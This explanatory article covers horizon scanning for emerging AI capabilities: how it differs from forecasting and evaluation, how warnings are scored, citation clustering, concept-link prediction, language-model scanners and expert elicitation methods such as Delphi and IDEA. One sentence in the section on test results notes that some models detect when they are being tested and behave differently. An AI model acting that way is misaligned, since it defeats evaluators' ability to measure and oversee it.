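# Horizon scanning for emerging AI capabilities

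## What horizon scanning is, and why evaluations come late

Horizon scanning is the organised search for early signs of developments that few people yet know about or measure. Governments, health services and food safety agencies use it to learn of new technologies and threats while they still have time to prepare. In artificial intelligence, it means looking for new techniques, and for trends in what AI systems can do, before they appear in test results. Scanners look for signals, which are dated, observable facts that make some future capability more or less likely. Examples include a paper that demonstrates a new training method and a developer's unusually large order for chips.

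Forecasting differs from horizon scanning in that a forecaster starts from a stated question and answers it with a probability. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by over 100 experts, describes a typical case, a pilot study in which forecasters estimated how likely it was that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts, gave 8%. Someone had to think of that question before forecasters could answer it, and scanning is one way to find out which questions to ask.

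An evaluation is a test that measures what an existing AI model can do. Many evaluations are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to compare models. An evaluator needs a model to test and a task to give it, but a horizon scanner may have neither.

Scanning is also narrower than foresight, the broader practice of thinking through alternative futures. In *Foresight and anticipatory governance* (2021), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines strategic foresight as the "structured and explicit exploration of multiple futures in order to inform decision-making", and lists scanning among its usual components. Cuhls (2020), in *Horizon Scanning in Foresight*, also treats foresight as the broader of the two. Scanning usually comes first. In the method used in the OECD's *Using foresight to anticipate emerging critical risks*, experts scan for faint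 signs of emerging risks with the help of patent analysis, crowd forecasts and generative AI, then build scenarios to explore how the risks might develop and interact.

### Where the method came from

The idea began in business management. Francis Aguilar's *Scanning the Business Environment* (1967) described environmental scanning, the systematic search of a firm's surroundings for information that bears on its future. Igor Ansoff added the concept of the weak signal in a 1975 article, "Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals". He argued that large, abrupt changes in a firm's surroundings tend to show up first as vague and partial signs, and that managers who wait for clear signs may no longer have time to react.

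The name "horizon scanning" came later. Bill Gates used it in 1995 as the title of an article on what information technology would bring by 2005. In 1997, a European workshop of 27 policy makers and researchers from 12 countries applied it to new medical technologies, and health care has had formal scanning programmes ever since. Britain set up a government Horizon Scanning Centre in 2005.

Horizon scanning is now common. The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* (2026) draws on 129 international exercises from 2020 to 2025, some by units inside governments and some by international initiatives. The technologies it picks out include advanced materials, quantum technologies and bioengineering, and the newer methods include using AI to analyse the material. Part of the groundwork came from the Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research (Fraunhofer ISI) in Germany,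 which gathered 64 openly available technology scans from the same years for its *Scan of scans*. These counts do not establish how often the exercises were right, and the OECD lists the interpretation of early signals among the difficulties and calls for robust standards.

### From an invention to a published score

Horizon scanning is useful even though laboratories and public institutes already test AI models, because a published test result comes only after a series of events that each take time.

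A new AI capability begins when someone invents a new way to train or use a model. If the inventor publishes the idea, anyone can read the paper and perhaps run the code, but if the inventor's company keeps it secret, only colleagues know about it.

The developer then tries the technique privately, on its own systems. Bengio and colleagues report that leading companies have more capable systems internally than the ones they offer to the public, and that AI companies spend most of their computing budget on research and development rather than on finished products. Staff see the results of these experiments, but outsiders have only indirect evidence, such as a purchase of chips, a run of new hires or an employee's remark at a conference.

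Then the developer builds the technique into a model. Pre-training, in which a model learns general patterns from very large amounts of text, images or sound, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training, which refines the model for particular uses, is done in rounds, with tests in between, until the results meet the developer's specifications. The developer sees the scores change from round to round, while outsiders may know that a data centre exists and roughly how large it is. This step now varies more, because a growing share of recent gains has come from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and such techniques can reach a finished model without a new round of pre-training.

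Even after a model is finished, the first requests do not reveal everything it can do. Capability elicitation means drawing out its full ability by prompting it, giving it tools or training it further. The developer's testers start this before release. Afterwards, anyone with access can join in, and outsiders may discover something the developer missed. Outsiders can do the most with open-weight models, whose internal parameters the developer publishes for download, because they can retrain these models as well as question them.

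Users may have seen the capability by now, but to measure it someone has to write a test, which involves choosing tasks, deciding what counts as success and checking that the answers were not in the training data. Existing tests often cannot be used instead. Bengio and colleagues describe many common ones as outdated, too narrow or contaminated (models have trained on the test questions). Others are saturated, with so many models scoring near the top that the test no longer distinguishes between them. Some models also detect that they are being tested and behave differently. Evaluators are best placed to observe this stage because they know which capabilities nobody is measuring.

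Publication comes last. Developers hold back much of what their internal tests find, so the public record is incomplete as well as late. Reviews add a further delay. The *International AI Safety Report*, for example, appeared in February 2026 and covers evidence published before December 2025, and that evidence described models that already existed.

The steps overlap in practice, and some cases skip one. Whether the result arrives too late depends on who needs it. In 2025 several developers tested new models before release, could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, and added safeguards. Those tests came in time for the release, but would have been too late for a ministry that needed to draft a law before such a model existed. Bengio and colleagues point out that leading systems improve from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years.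 They call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may adopt measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave the public exposed.

### What step-by-step addition released

A test can miss a capability even when the model is finished and the test already exists. Bengio and colleagues give the example of adding large numbers. Language models' performance on this task jumped once people prompted them to work step by step, rather than only improving gradually as developers made the models larger.

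The reason has to do with the order of the digits. Take 9980 + 29, which makes 10009. A model that must answer at once has to write the leading 1 first. But that 1 comes from a carry that starts in the tens column, where 8 and 2 make 10, and runs through the hundreds and the thousands. The model would have to work out the whole carry internally before writing any digits.

*Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning* (2022) contains a prompt that sets out the same sum the way a schoolchild would:

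1. Units: 0 + 9 = 9. Write 9, carry 0.
2. Tens: 8 + 2 = 10. Write 0, carry 1.
3. Hundreds: 9 + 1 = 10. Write 0, carry 1.
4. Thousands: 9 + 1 = 10. Write 0, carry 1.
5. Nothing is left but the carry. Write 1.

Each carry is now written in the text, where the model can use it for the next column. A prompt like this adds a few worked sums to the request, and the model continues in the same layout. The model's parameters don't change.

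*Show Your Work* (2021) offers a controlled comparison, though its models received extra training, not just a new prompt. The researchers trained models of between 2 million and 1 billion parameters on 100,000 addition problems with numbers of up to eight digits. They gave some models only the problem and the answer, and gave others the intermediate steps as well, written out on what they called a scratchpad. On new problems of the same length, models with a scratchpad could do the task once they passed a critical size, while models without one failed even at the largest size. When the researchers tested numbers of nine and ten digits, longer than any in the training problems, the models without a scratchpad failed completely, while those with one improved consistently as model size increased.

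Suppose an evaluator had asked a language model for just the answers to long additions and, when it failed, reported that it could not add long numbers. The finding would have been accurate for that way of asking, but badly wrong as a guide to what people would soon get the same model to do.

Thorough elicitation, in which evaluators try several prompts, supply tools and perhaps add some training, narrows the gap but cannot close it. Evaluators can only try techniques they know about, and the technique that matters may not exist yet or may be in private use elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues similarly conclude from the evaluation literature that it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system *cannot* do something, because results depend so heavily on the prompt and the chosen examples. They also reproduce results showing that performance depends on the computing power available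 at the time of use. A model called s1 did substantially better on competition mathematics and PhD-level science questions when it could spend more computation on each answer. Developers have since made written-out steps part of training itself, in what the field calls reasoning models.

Addition is a convenient example because anyone can check the answer, but one example does not show how often a new technique will bring out a capability so suddenly. Researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are.

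### Techniques and trends

Scanners of AI look for two kinds of target. One is a technique, meaning a new way of training or using a model, such as the scratchpad. A technique usually first appears in a demonstration, often a small one on an unimpressive task, and the scanner has to judge whether it will matter on larger models and harder problems. Past trend data doesn't help much with that judgment.

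A capability trend, by contrast, is a series of measurements that seems to be moving in a consistent direction. The best-known example is the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled human would need. Bengio and colleagues report that, at a success rate of 80%, this length doubled roughly every seven months over six years and had reached about half an hour. If the pace held, systems would manage tasks of several hours by 2027 and of several days by 2030. Evaluations supply the data here, and the scanner looks ahead to levels that no model has yet reached. The scanner also needs to watch the rate of growth as closely as the level. METR, the research organisation that takes these measurements, reported in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that the length of task which models complete half the time had doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that rate,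 models would reach any given level much sooner than the older figure suggests.

A scan that tracks only trends will miss some techniques, such as distillation. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and the student gains much of the teacher's ability at low cost. This lets more people build capable models, but it does not directly raise the best score in the world, because the teacher must already exist. A chart of the best scores would therefore not show it. A scan that tracks only techniques can miss a capability that passes an important level through steady growth in computing power, without any notable new idea.

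### How to score a warning

Any warning system makes two kinds of error, missing things that happen and warning of things that do not. In a hypothetical example, a scanning team lists 100 possible developments, flags some as likely to arrive within three years, and checks the whole list at the end of that period.

| | The development arrived | It did not arrive |
|---|---|---|
| The team flagged it | 8 (hits) | 18 (false alarms) |
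| The team did not flag it | 2 (misses) | 72 (correct silences) |

The hit rate is the share of real developments that the team flagged in advance, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of cases without a real development that the team flagged anyway, here 18 of 90, or 20%. Precision is the share of flags that turned out to be correct, here 8 of 26, or about 31%.

So a team that catches four developments in five can still be wrong in more than two flags out of three. The explanation is that real developments are rare. If *p* is the share of listed items that really arrive, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

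precision = *hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

If the two rates stay the same but the list grows to 1,000 items, of which 10 are real, the team scores 8 hits and 198 false alarms, and precision drops to about 4%. The hit rate is the figure a scanning team will be keenest to quote, but a reader who knows only that rate cannot tell these two situations apart.

Correct silences are the hardest to count, because the team must have recorded the candidates it considered and decided not to flag. If a team publishes only its warnings, no one can work out its false-alarm rate. Each flag also needs a deadline, because without one a warning can never turn out false, since the predicted capability could still arrive later.

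None of these three measures reflects how early a warning came, so a flag raised the day before an event counts as a hit even though it is nearly worthless. Lead time does reflect this, because it is the interval between a warning and the arrival of what it warned of. *Models of Horizon Scanning*, a Fraunhofer ISI study for the European Commission, presents gaining lead time as a purpose of scanning. Measuring it in AI requires a definition of "arrival". Counting up to the day an evaluation is published makes a scan look better than it is, since the capability may have been in private use for months by then. The stricter date is the day somebody first had a working system with the capability, but outsiders often learn that date only in retrospect, if at all.

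## Monitoring papers, code and other public traces

Most horizon scans begin with public documents, because anyone can read a preprint (a paper posted before peer review) on the day it appears. The volume of these documents makes them difficult to monitor. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* (Miles, Wakimoto et al., 2025) divides a systematic scan into five stages. A scan for AI capabilities can follow much the same order: deciding on the questions, picking the sources, monitoring and filtering them, having people judge what remains, and reporting the result.

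### From a question to a dated record

The team sets its questions first because what counts as relevant depends on them. A specific question such as "Which methods let a model go on learning after its release?" gives the team something to search for and a reason to reject most of what it sees, while "What is new in AI?" matches every paper published that month. Miles and colleagues consider human judgement central at this stage and expect AI tools to help with little beyond background reading.

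Next the team chooses its sources.

| Source | What a scanner can learn from it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Preprints | A new method, usually with small experiments | Authors choose what to publish |
| Code repositories | Whether outsiders can run a method, and how fast they take it up | Popular code is often unimportant |
| Model cards (documents that developers publish with a model) | Test results, safeguards, sometimes hints about training | They appear only at release |
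| Patents | What a company thinks worth protecting | Patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after filing |
| Job advertisements | Which skills a laboratory wants to buy | They show intentions, and vaguely |
| Chip purchases | The possible scale of future training | They reveal nothing about technique |

Horizon scans can also combine documents with expert input. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's twice-yearly *AIxBio Horizon Scans*, which cover AI in the life sciences, draw on published and technical literature, 10 to 20 experts, and a working group that reviews the draft.

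A filter then removes most of the material, by keyword, by field or with a language model, and people read the rest. They have to work out whether an item is relevant to one of the questions, whether anyone has reproduced the result, and whether the method could plausibly work on larger models.

Finally, the team records both when each signal's event happened and when the team learned of it. These dates can be far apart. Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020), in *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research*, list when papers entered their copy of Scopus, a large citation database. About 31% of the papers from 2015 arrived only after the January 2016 update. A team that later tests its method on everything published by the end of 2015 would include hundreds of thousands of papers that it could not have seen at the time.

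### Clusters of papers that are about to grow

A keyword search finds only topics the scanner can already name. Clustering avoids this limit by grouping papers according to the citations between them. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University uses this method in its Map of Science. Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues (2021) describe an early version in *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*. They applied the Leiden algorithm to 1.4 billion citation links to search for groups of papers that cite each other far more often than expected by chance. After they dissolved the smallest groups, about 127,000 clusters remained, including 600 large clusters devoted mainly to AI. CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) now also uses the similarity of titles and abstracts to form clusters, and ETO's *Documentation* gives the current total as nearly 92,000.

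Klavans and colleagues developed the growth forecast. They count a cluster as growing exceptionally if its share of the world's papers rises by at least 8% a year, measured from its previous peak to a target year three years after the forecast:

annual growth factor = (share in target year / share in peak year)^(1 / years between them).

A cluster that is at its peak when the forecast is made has to grow 26% in three years. One that peaked two years earlier has to end up 47% above that peak, so just returning to it isn't enough.

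The forecast itself is a weighted sum of four standardised measurements:

score = 0.473 × youth of the papers + 0.292 × stage + 0.113 × papers in top journals + 0.100 × change in the age of references.

Youth is the average of 1/(age + 1) over the cluster's papers from the last ten years. Stage is 1/(1 + years since the peak), and the last term detects clusters whose authors have begun citing more recent work. These terms mostly measure momentum. In one of the two maps that Klavans and colleagues tested, 18% of the larger clusters at their peak went on to exceptional growth, compared with 0.03% of those that had peaked more than five years earlier.

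To score the forecasts, they borrowed the critical success index from meteorology, which is hits divided by the sum of hits, false alarms and misses. The index leaves out correct forecasts that nothing will happen, which are so common that they would dominate the score. Their standard for comparison was storm warnings issued three days ahead, which are right about one time in three and miss about half the storms, for an index of 25%. In computing, only 172 of 3,261 clusters grew exceptionally, and a test on 2014 data produced a precision of 43% and a hit rate of 65%. Eight of the ten computing clusters with the highest scores grew exceptionally, including software-defined networks and the internet of things.

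Those figures somewhat overstate how well the method would forecast. Klavans and colleagues set the number of flags at one and a half times the number of clusters that actually grew exceptionally, which no forecaster knows in advance. They also fitted the weights to data that included the 2014 outcomes, although this probably mattered less because there were only four weights and some 160,000 cases.

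Later results were much worse. Rahkovsky and colleagues applied the method to a larger and messier collection of papers and got an average index of 17% overall and 19% for AI clusters. The AI figure ranged from 8% to 43%, mainly because the clustering algorithm has a random element and produced different AI clusters from run to run. In actual use, only about 10% of the clusters that the model flagged grew as predicted, according to ETO's *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science*. In the data that CSET used to train a replacement, just under 9% of clusters were in the fast-growing class. If a similar share applied to the old forecasts, the model was hardly better than picking clusters at random.

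The replacement is a neural network that uses 141 features of each cluster, such as its age, its share of preprints and the number of international collaborations. ETO reports huge gains in predictive power. However, CSET tested the model on held-out clusters from the same years as the training data, which is easier than forecasting future years. The model's forecasts from the July 2026 update cover 2026 to 2028, so the first fair test is still some time away.

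Even a much better model would have trouble with new techniques. ETO last redrew the clusters in 2025 and assigns each new paper to the existing cluster it cites most, so the first papers on a new training method are placed in the cluster of the older method they build on. Klavans and colleagues also advise against using publication data for forecasts of less than two years, because publication takes too long. Their list of AI clusters expected to grow after 2018 began with generative adversarial networks, a kind of image-generating model that already had 964 papers that year. Such a forecast can help a funding agency with its budget, but it comes too late for a team that wants to hear about a technique by its tenth paper.

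### Pairs of concepts that nobody has yet combined

Concept-link prediction is more fine-grained. A program extracts concepts from papers and builds a network in which two concepts are linked if some paper mentions both. It then learns, starting from the network in a past year, which unlinked pairs later became linked. A pair such as "diffusion model" and "protein design" might look promising because the two concepts already share many neighbours and both are spreading quickly.

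Krenn and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, describe Science4Cast, a public contest they ran to predict the direction of AI research from a network of more than 64,000 concepts found in over 100,000 AI papers. To their surprise, the best entries used network features that people had chosen by hand, and beat systems that learned directly from the raw network.

*Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs* (Gu and Krenn, 2024) went on to predict which pairs would have a high impact. A network trained on 2016 data reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.948 on the evaluation data for 2019. AUC is the probability that the network ranks a randomly chosen high-impact pair above a randomly chosen other pair, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

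A scanning team should be careful with this AUC score because, unlike precision, it does not reflect how rare the real cases are. Among 64,000 concepts there are about two billion possible pairs, so a program that wrongly flagged only 1% of them would produce some 20 million false leads. The team would want to know how many of the program's top hundred pairs turned out to matter.

More recent work addresses another problem: a shared mention may mean little, because a paper can name a concept only to exclude it. *SCoR* (2026) therefore splits the forecast into three events: the concepts appear in the same paper, the paper supports a real relation between them, and the relation has a particular type, such as using, replacing or contradicting. The probabilities multiply. To take invented numbers, if a pair has a 40% chance of appearing together, half of such appearances express a real relation,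 and a quarter of those relations are replacements, the chance of a replacement is 5%. Different names for the same concept also have to be merged, or a program will count "ViT" and "vision transformer" as two concepts.

Two other successors add information to the network. *Explainable Forecasting of Scientific Breakthroughs from Concept Network Dynamics* (2026) forecasts how strong a future link will be as well as whether it will form. The experiments in *Time-Aligned Evolving Concept Graphs for Scientific Relation Forecasting* (2026) indicate that predictions improve when they draw on how authors have recently begun to use a concept as well as on the network's shape. All of these methods need the concept to have a name, and a technique in its first months often has several names or none.

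### Which of two ideas will work better

A scan may turn up two new training methods when the team has time to look into only one. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model can pick the better method before anybody runs the experiment. They took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, wrote summaries without the results, and counted the idea that did better on more benchmarks as the winner. They then trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and connected it to a program that searches earlier literature. Each of the 1,585 test pairs contained at least one idea from after the model's knowledge cut-off. They gave the model each pair in both orders and counted an answer that changed with the order as wrong.

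In one example of capability elicitation, GPT-4.1 got about 52% right without the special training, which is no better than guessing. The system with that training got 77% right.

The comparison with people is fragile, partly because it covers only 45 pairs. Wen and colleagues recruited 25 specialists in language processing, who spent 9.1 minutes on each judgement, and took a majority vote of five for each pair. The experts got 22 pairs right (48.9%) and the system got 29 (64.4%). With so few pairs, the system's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 50% to 77%. When Wen and colleagues kept only the best expert on each topic, chosen with hindsight, the human score rose to 27 correct.

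The system was also 63.6% accurate on 35 unpublished ideas that other researchers had carried out. This figure is probably more relevant to horizon scanning, because published papers are a biased sample of ideas and nothing about these projects could have leaked into the training data.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, got a similar result from a far smaller model. They built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards and trained a model with 8 billion parameters, small enough for a modest research group to run. It picked the winner in 77.1% of the 869 test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without such training. A version that explained its reasoning before answering scored 71.35%. In this main test, however, the training and test sets covered the same years, so the model could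 learn from work published after the ideas it was judging. Mule and colleagues report that the skill also transfers to a separate set of pairs from 2024 onwards.

Both systems choose between ideas that someone has already found, and both define success as a higher score on an existing benchmark. They would miss a method that matters for something nobody measures yet. Small experiments also don't establish that a method will still help on a model a thousand times larger. The systems might still help people decide what to read first.

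### Language models as scanners

One shortcut is to ask a language model to do the whole scan, and *BackTrend* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this. Zhou and colleagues took 25 AI topics that were well established by 2024, such as large language models, and worked backwards through the literature to find research directions that had been rare at first and then spread. One was retrieval-augmented language models, which look up documents before answering. Each direction had to grow from a low base without collapsing, and its frequency in 2024 had to exceed its earlier peak by at least 20%. Because the names of ideas change, they measured the 2024 frequency by counting papers that cited the early work. Two researchers checked the 125 candidates that passed and kept 66.

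Seven AI systems, some with search tools, then had to name these precursors from evidence published before the end of 2023. The best scored 10.1% on F1, which combines precision and hit rate and is high only when both are. Ten suggestions per topic covered at most 18.5% of the precursors on the list. Many answers sounded sensible but were too broad, too narrow or about a neighbouring topic. More searching improved the results up to a moderate amount, then stopped helping.

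Some of the failure may come from the answer key, which has only 66 items and none for seven of the topics. A system that named a real precursor missing from the list got no credit. But the systems also had an advantage that no scanner has, since Zhou and colleagues told them which topics would become important. One of them, GPT-5.4, is a 2026 model whose training data presumably included many later papers. On balance, the test is strong evidence against handing over the search for weak signals to current tools.

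*PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem. When models were used to simulate a year of future AI papers, the results were less varied and less novel than the papers people wrote in the same period. Someone who asks a language model what is coming next should therefore expect to hear about the more ordinary developments, which a scan needs least help finding.

The tools do better at the clerical part of the work. Miles and colleagues describe uses such as finding relevant passages in a large literature, summarising long documents and spotting anomalies in data, all with a person checking for invented material. But the output can be shallow. When Miles and colleagues asked Microsoft's Copilot for weak signals of a disease outbreak, and then for signals that the disease would spread beyond the first outbreak, the two answers were practically identical.

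### What a filter costs in reading time

Suppose 10,000 papers appear in a month and five of them matter. A filter catches four of the five and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,995, or about 100. The team then receives about 104 papers, of which four matter. The filter's precision is about 3.8%, so a reader goes through about 26 papers for each one that matters.

This is still much better than no filter. If each paper takes 9.1 minutes, the time experts in Wen and colleagues' study needed to compare two ideas from summaries, reading everything would take about 1,500 hours a month, or ten full-time staff. Reading the 104 papers would take about 16 hours, or 79 if five people judged each one independently.

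A second filter can reduce this further. Say that it keeps 80% of the important papers that reach it and 10% of the others.

| Arrangement | Important papers left (of 5) | False flags left | Precision | Reading time per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First filter alone | 4 | 100 | 3.8% | 16 hours |
| The same, then a second filter | 3.2 on average | 10 | 24% | 2 hours |
| A looser first filter (catches all five, wrongly flags 5%), then the second | 4 | 50 | 7.4% | 8 hours |

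The setup in the middle row has by far the best precision, but it misses almost one more important paper a month than the first filter alone. The setup in the last row finds as many important papers as the first filter alone, with half the reading. This is the usual argument for a generous first stage and a strict second one, provided that the second stage is practical to run on 505 papers.

The calculation assumes that the two filters make errors independently. If both read only abstracts, the same overconfident abstracts will probably mislead both, and the second filter will remove far fewer false flags than the table shows. Reading the full text is worth the extra computation. In a trial on 600 pairs, Wen and colleagues found that giving GPT-4.1 the abstracts of related papers lowered its accuracy from 42% to 38.8%, while summaries of the whole papers raised it to 53%. The abstracts also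 biased the model towards older ideas, which is an especially harmful bias in horizon scanning.

The first filter missed the fifth paper, leaving it among 9,896 rejected papers. A reader who checks 100 of those at random has a 1% chance of finding it, so a team cannot learn its hit rate from a month's work. It can run the filter on papers from several years ago, now that the important ones are known, and count how many it catches. Even this test overstates the hit rate, because whoever designed the filter knows how those years turned out.

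### What laboratories keep to themselves

Monitoring publications misses work that is never published, so secrecy can make an active field look inactive. In the 2018 list by Klavans and colleagues, Google's parent company, Alphabet, was the most prolific publisher in three of the ten highest-scoring AI clusters, and Microsoft was in one. At that time, counting papers was a fair way to follow industrial research. If such a company stops publishing on a topic, the cluster's growth slows and its score falls, even if the company has doubled its effort.

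Outsiders know of individual cases in which companies withheld information, but cannot tell from these how often it happens. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives no details of the model's size, hardware, training computation, data or training method, citing competition and safety. OpenAI also said that year that it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer between the end of training and the public release. One model from 2023 cannot establish a typical delay, and the techniques used in a model are older than the model. If a company never publishes a technique, it may not appear in the literature until someone else discovers it.

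A delay between the start of work on a technique and its first public trace reduces the lead time by the same amount. Suppose analysts flag a technique when the first preprint appears and expect a working system in twelve months. If a laboratory began work on the same technique eight months before the preprint and also needs twelve months, the analysts have four months' warning.

NTI notes that gains in capability often appear in model releases, preprints, product launches and benchmark results before they reach the peer-reviewed literature. Scanning these sources detects advances sooner than waiting for journals, although a product launch is already a late sign. Earlier signs are less direct. Large chip orders and new power connections suggest that a company is preparing for more computation, but the company may use it to serve customers rather than train new models. Job advertisements can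 show that a company is changing direction, and patents may eventually confirm it.

Work by universities and developers of open-weight models can indicate what larger laboratories are able to do, even without information from inside them. If several small groups independently get the same idea to work, a laboratory with a thousand times their computing power could probably do so too, and may have already. This inference is most reliable for techniques that are cheap to try, and fails for those that work only at a scale outsiders can't afford.

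A scanner can also learn from what researchers stop publishing. ETO lists each cluster's leading authors and its share of papers with industry authors, so a scanner can check whether a company's researchers have stopped publishing on a subject they used to write about every few months. They may have lost interest, but that is less likely if their employer is also advertising for people with the same skills and has just ordered a large number of chips. It is then worth asking people who know the field. Some of them will know of unpublished work, and outside evaluators placed inside laboratories may see it directly, though they can report it only if their agreements allow.

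## Questioning expert panels and ranking their answers

Specialists often hear about work that has not yet appeared in a preprint, and they can judge whether a new method is likely to matter. An ordinary meeting is a poor way to find out what they think, because members tend to fall in with the prevailing view (groupthink) and shift their estimates towards the first number mentioned (anchoring). Expert elicitation uses structured procedures to collect and combine specialists' judgements while limiting these effects. Horizon scanners mostly use the Delphi method or a newer variant of it, the IDEA protocol.

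### Delphi: anonymous rounds with feedback

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method for forecasting. A facilitator sends the same questions to every member of a panel, and each member answers alone, in writing. The facilitator then sends the panel an anonymised summary of the answers. Members consider it and answer again, sometimes for several rounds.

Because members answer alone first, they cannot simply copy the best-known person on the panel. Anonymity makes it easier for them to disagree with a senior colleague or change their minds without embarrassment. The summary shares facts that only one or two members knew, so everyone can use them in later rounds. *The Delphi technique in ecology and biological conservation* (2015), a review, lists weaker social pressure among the method's major strengths compared with other group techniques.

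Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, used Delphi to decide what researchers who forecast AI should work on. They invited 32 specialists, of whom 15 took part. In the first round, the facilitators asked four open questions, including which research questions and methods deserved priority. They merged duplicate answers, grouped related ones and sent the result back for comment. In the second round, 12 of the 15 rated each item's importance and feasibility from 1 to 5. Topics rated near the top included how to validate forecasts before all the events have happened and how to make forecasts useful for decisions.

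The study also shows two weaknesses of Delphi. Only 12 of the 32 people invited completed it, and the facilitators had considerable influence because they decided which answers counted as duplicates. A recent variant, Real-Time AI Delphi, uses generative AI to support the exchange between panel members. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), this could shorten the process and reduce dropout among experts.

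### IDEA: private estimates around an open discussion

The IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", grew out of the Australian government's requests for better decisions on biosecurity. Its developers later tested it in a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes the steps.

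| Step | What happens | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Each expert researches the questions and gives a private first estimate | Copying, and anchoring on a colleague's figure |
| Discuss | The experts see all the estimates under code names, and a facilitator asks what could make the true figure higher or lower | Misread questions, and evidence that only one member knows |
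| Estimate | Each expert gives a second private estimate | Pressure to agree with the group |
| Aggregate | An analyst combines the second estimates with a formula | A dominant member deciding what the group thinks |

The discussion does not aim at consensus. Its purpose is to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and test the reasoning.

To estimate a quantity, each expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess, in that order, then states how confident they are that the range contains the true value. Starting with the extremes makes people consider evidence on both sides before they settle on a figure. To estimate the probability of a single event, experts give the same three values but don't state their confidence in the range.

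Experts choose different confidence levels, so the analyst rescales their ranges to a common one, often 80%. If *B* is the best guess, *L* and *U* the lowest and highest values, *C* the expert's confidence and *S* the common level, then

new lower limit = *B* − (*B* − *L*) × *S*/*C*

new upper limit = *B* + (*U* − *B*) × *S*/*C*.

Suppose an expert expects a capability in 30 months, with a range of 18 to 54 months, and is 60% confident in that range. Stretching the range to 80% confidence gives 14 to 62 months. This method is crude, but experts can correct the result in the second round, and they are less overconfident when they choose their own confidence level.

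Hemming and colleagues illustrate the effect of discussion with a question about the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, all but one of the experts gave a best guess of 0.5 or less, but the remaining guess was high enough to raise the mean to 10.16. After the discussion, three experts, including the outlier, revised their estimates, and the mean fell to 0.32, close to the true figure of 0.14. A median would have been close to the true figure from the start, but it would not have prompted anyone to ask about the outlier's reasoning.

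The developers also report, in *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, that IDEA has helped groups predict which research findings other scientists could replicate. The aggregation step has weaker support. IDEA usually averages the experts' lower limits, best guesses and upper limits separately, and Hemming and colleagues acknowledge that this did poorly in later tests on data from 73 expert studies. Fitting a probability distribution to each expert's answers and then combining the distributions did better.

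### Two scans of bioengineering

Two horizon scans published in the journal *eLife* show how such a procedure works with a long list of candidates. Wintle, Boehm and colleagues (2017) ran the first, *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, with researchers, security specialists and people from industry. Kemp, Adam and colleagues (2020) ran the second, *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, under the IDEA name.

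| | 2017 scan | 2020 scan |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 27, from the UK and US | 38, from six continents |
| Issues after merging duplicates | 70 | 83 |
| Shortlist | 34 | 41 |
| Final list | 20 | 20 |

Each participant proposed two to five issues. In 2017 the organisers sent round an example to show how broad an issue should be. Research that could be used for good or harm was too broad, and a single symposium on a moratorium was too narrow. Changes in the regulation of experiments that give a pathogen new abilities were about right. A broad topic tends to score higher because it contains many smaller ones, but it gives a decision maker little to act on.

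Participants then anonymously scored every issue on a scale up to 1,000 for "suitability", which combined plausibility, novelty and impact on society. They also noted whether they had already heard of each issue. Before the organisers of the 2017 scan cut the list, any participant could keep an issue that was about to be dropped. Participants kept two this way, and a third issue joined the shortlist later.

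In 2017, each shortlisted issue went to two or three investigators, who were generally not experts on it and had not proposed it. They checked whether it was plausible, new and important enough. At a workshop in Cambridge, participants discussed the issues one by one and scored them again in private. In the final discussion, they merged two overlapping issues, which made room for the issue ranked 21st. They also voted to replace brain–machine interfaces, which they considered outside the field.

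Kemp and colleagues kept this procedure and added some protections. Anyone who had proposed an issue had to stay silent until at least three others had spoken. Two participants had secret instructions to propose speculative issues, and two others to argue against the prevailing view at the workshop.

The 2017 list included human genome editing, gene drives with built-in limits (a gene drive is an inherited change designed to spread through a wild population), and illegal drugs made by engineered yeast. The 2020 list included the design of proteins for a chosen function, automated "cloud labs" that run experiments to order, and malicious uses of neurochemistry. Both teams left their 20 issues unranked in the articles to avoid exaggerating small differences in score, although Kemp and colleagues give the rankings in supplementary material.

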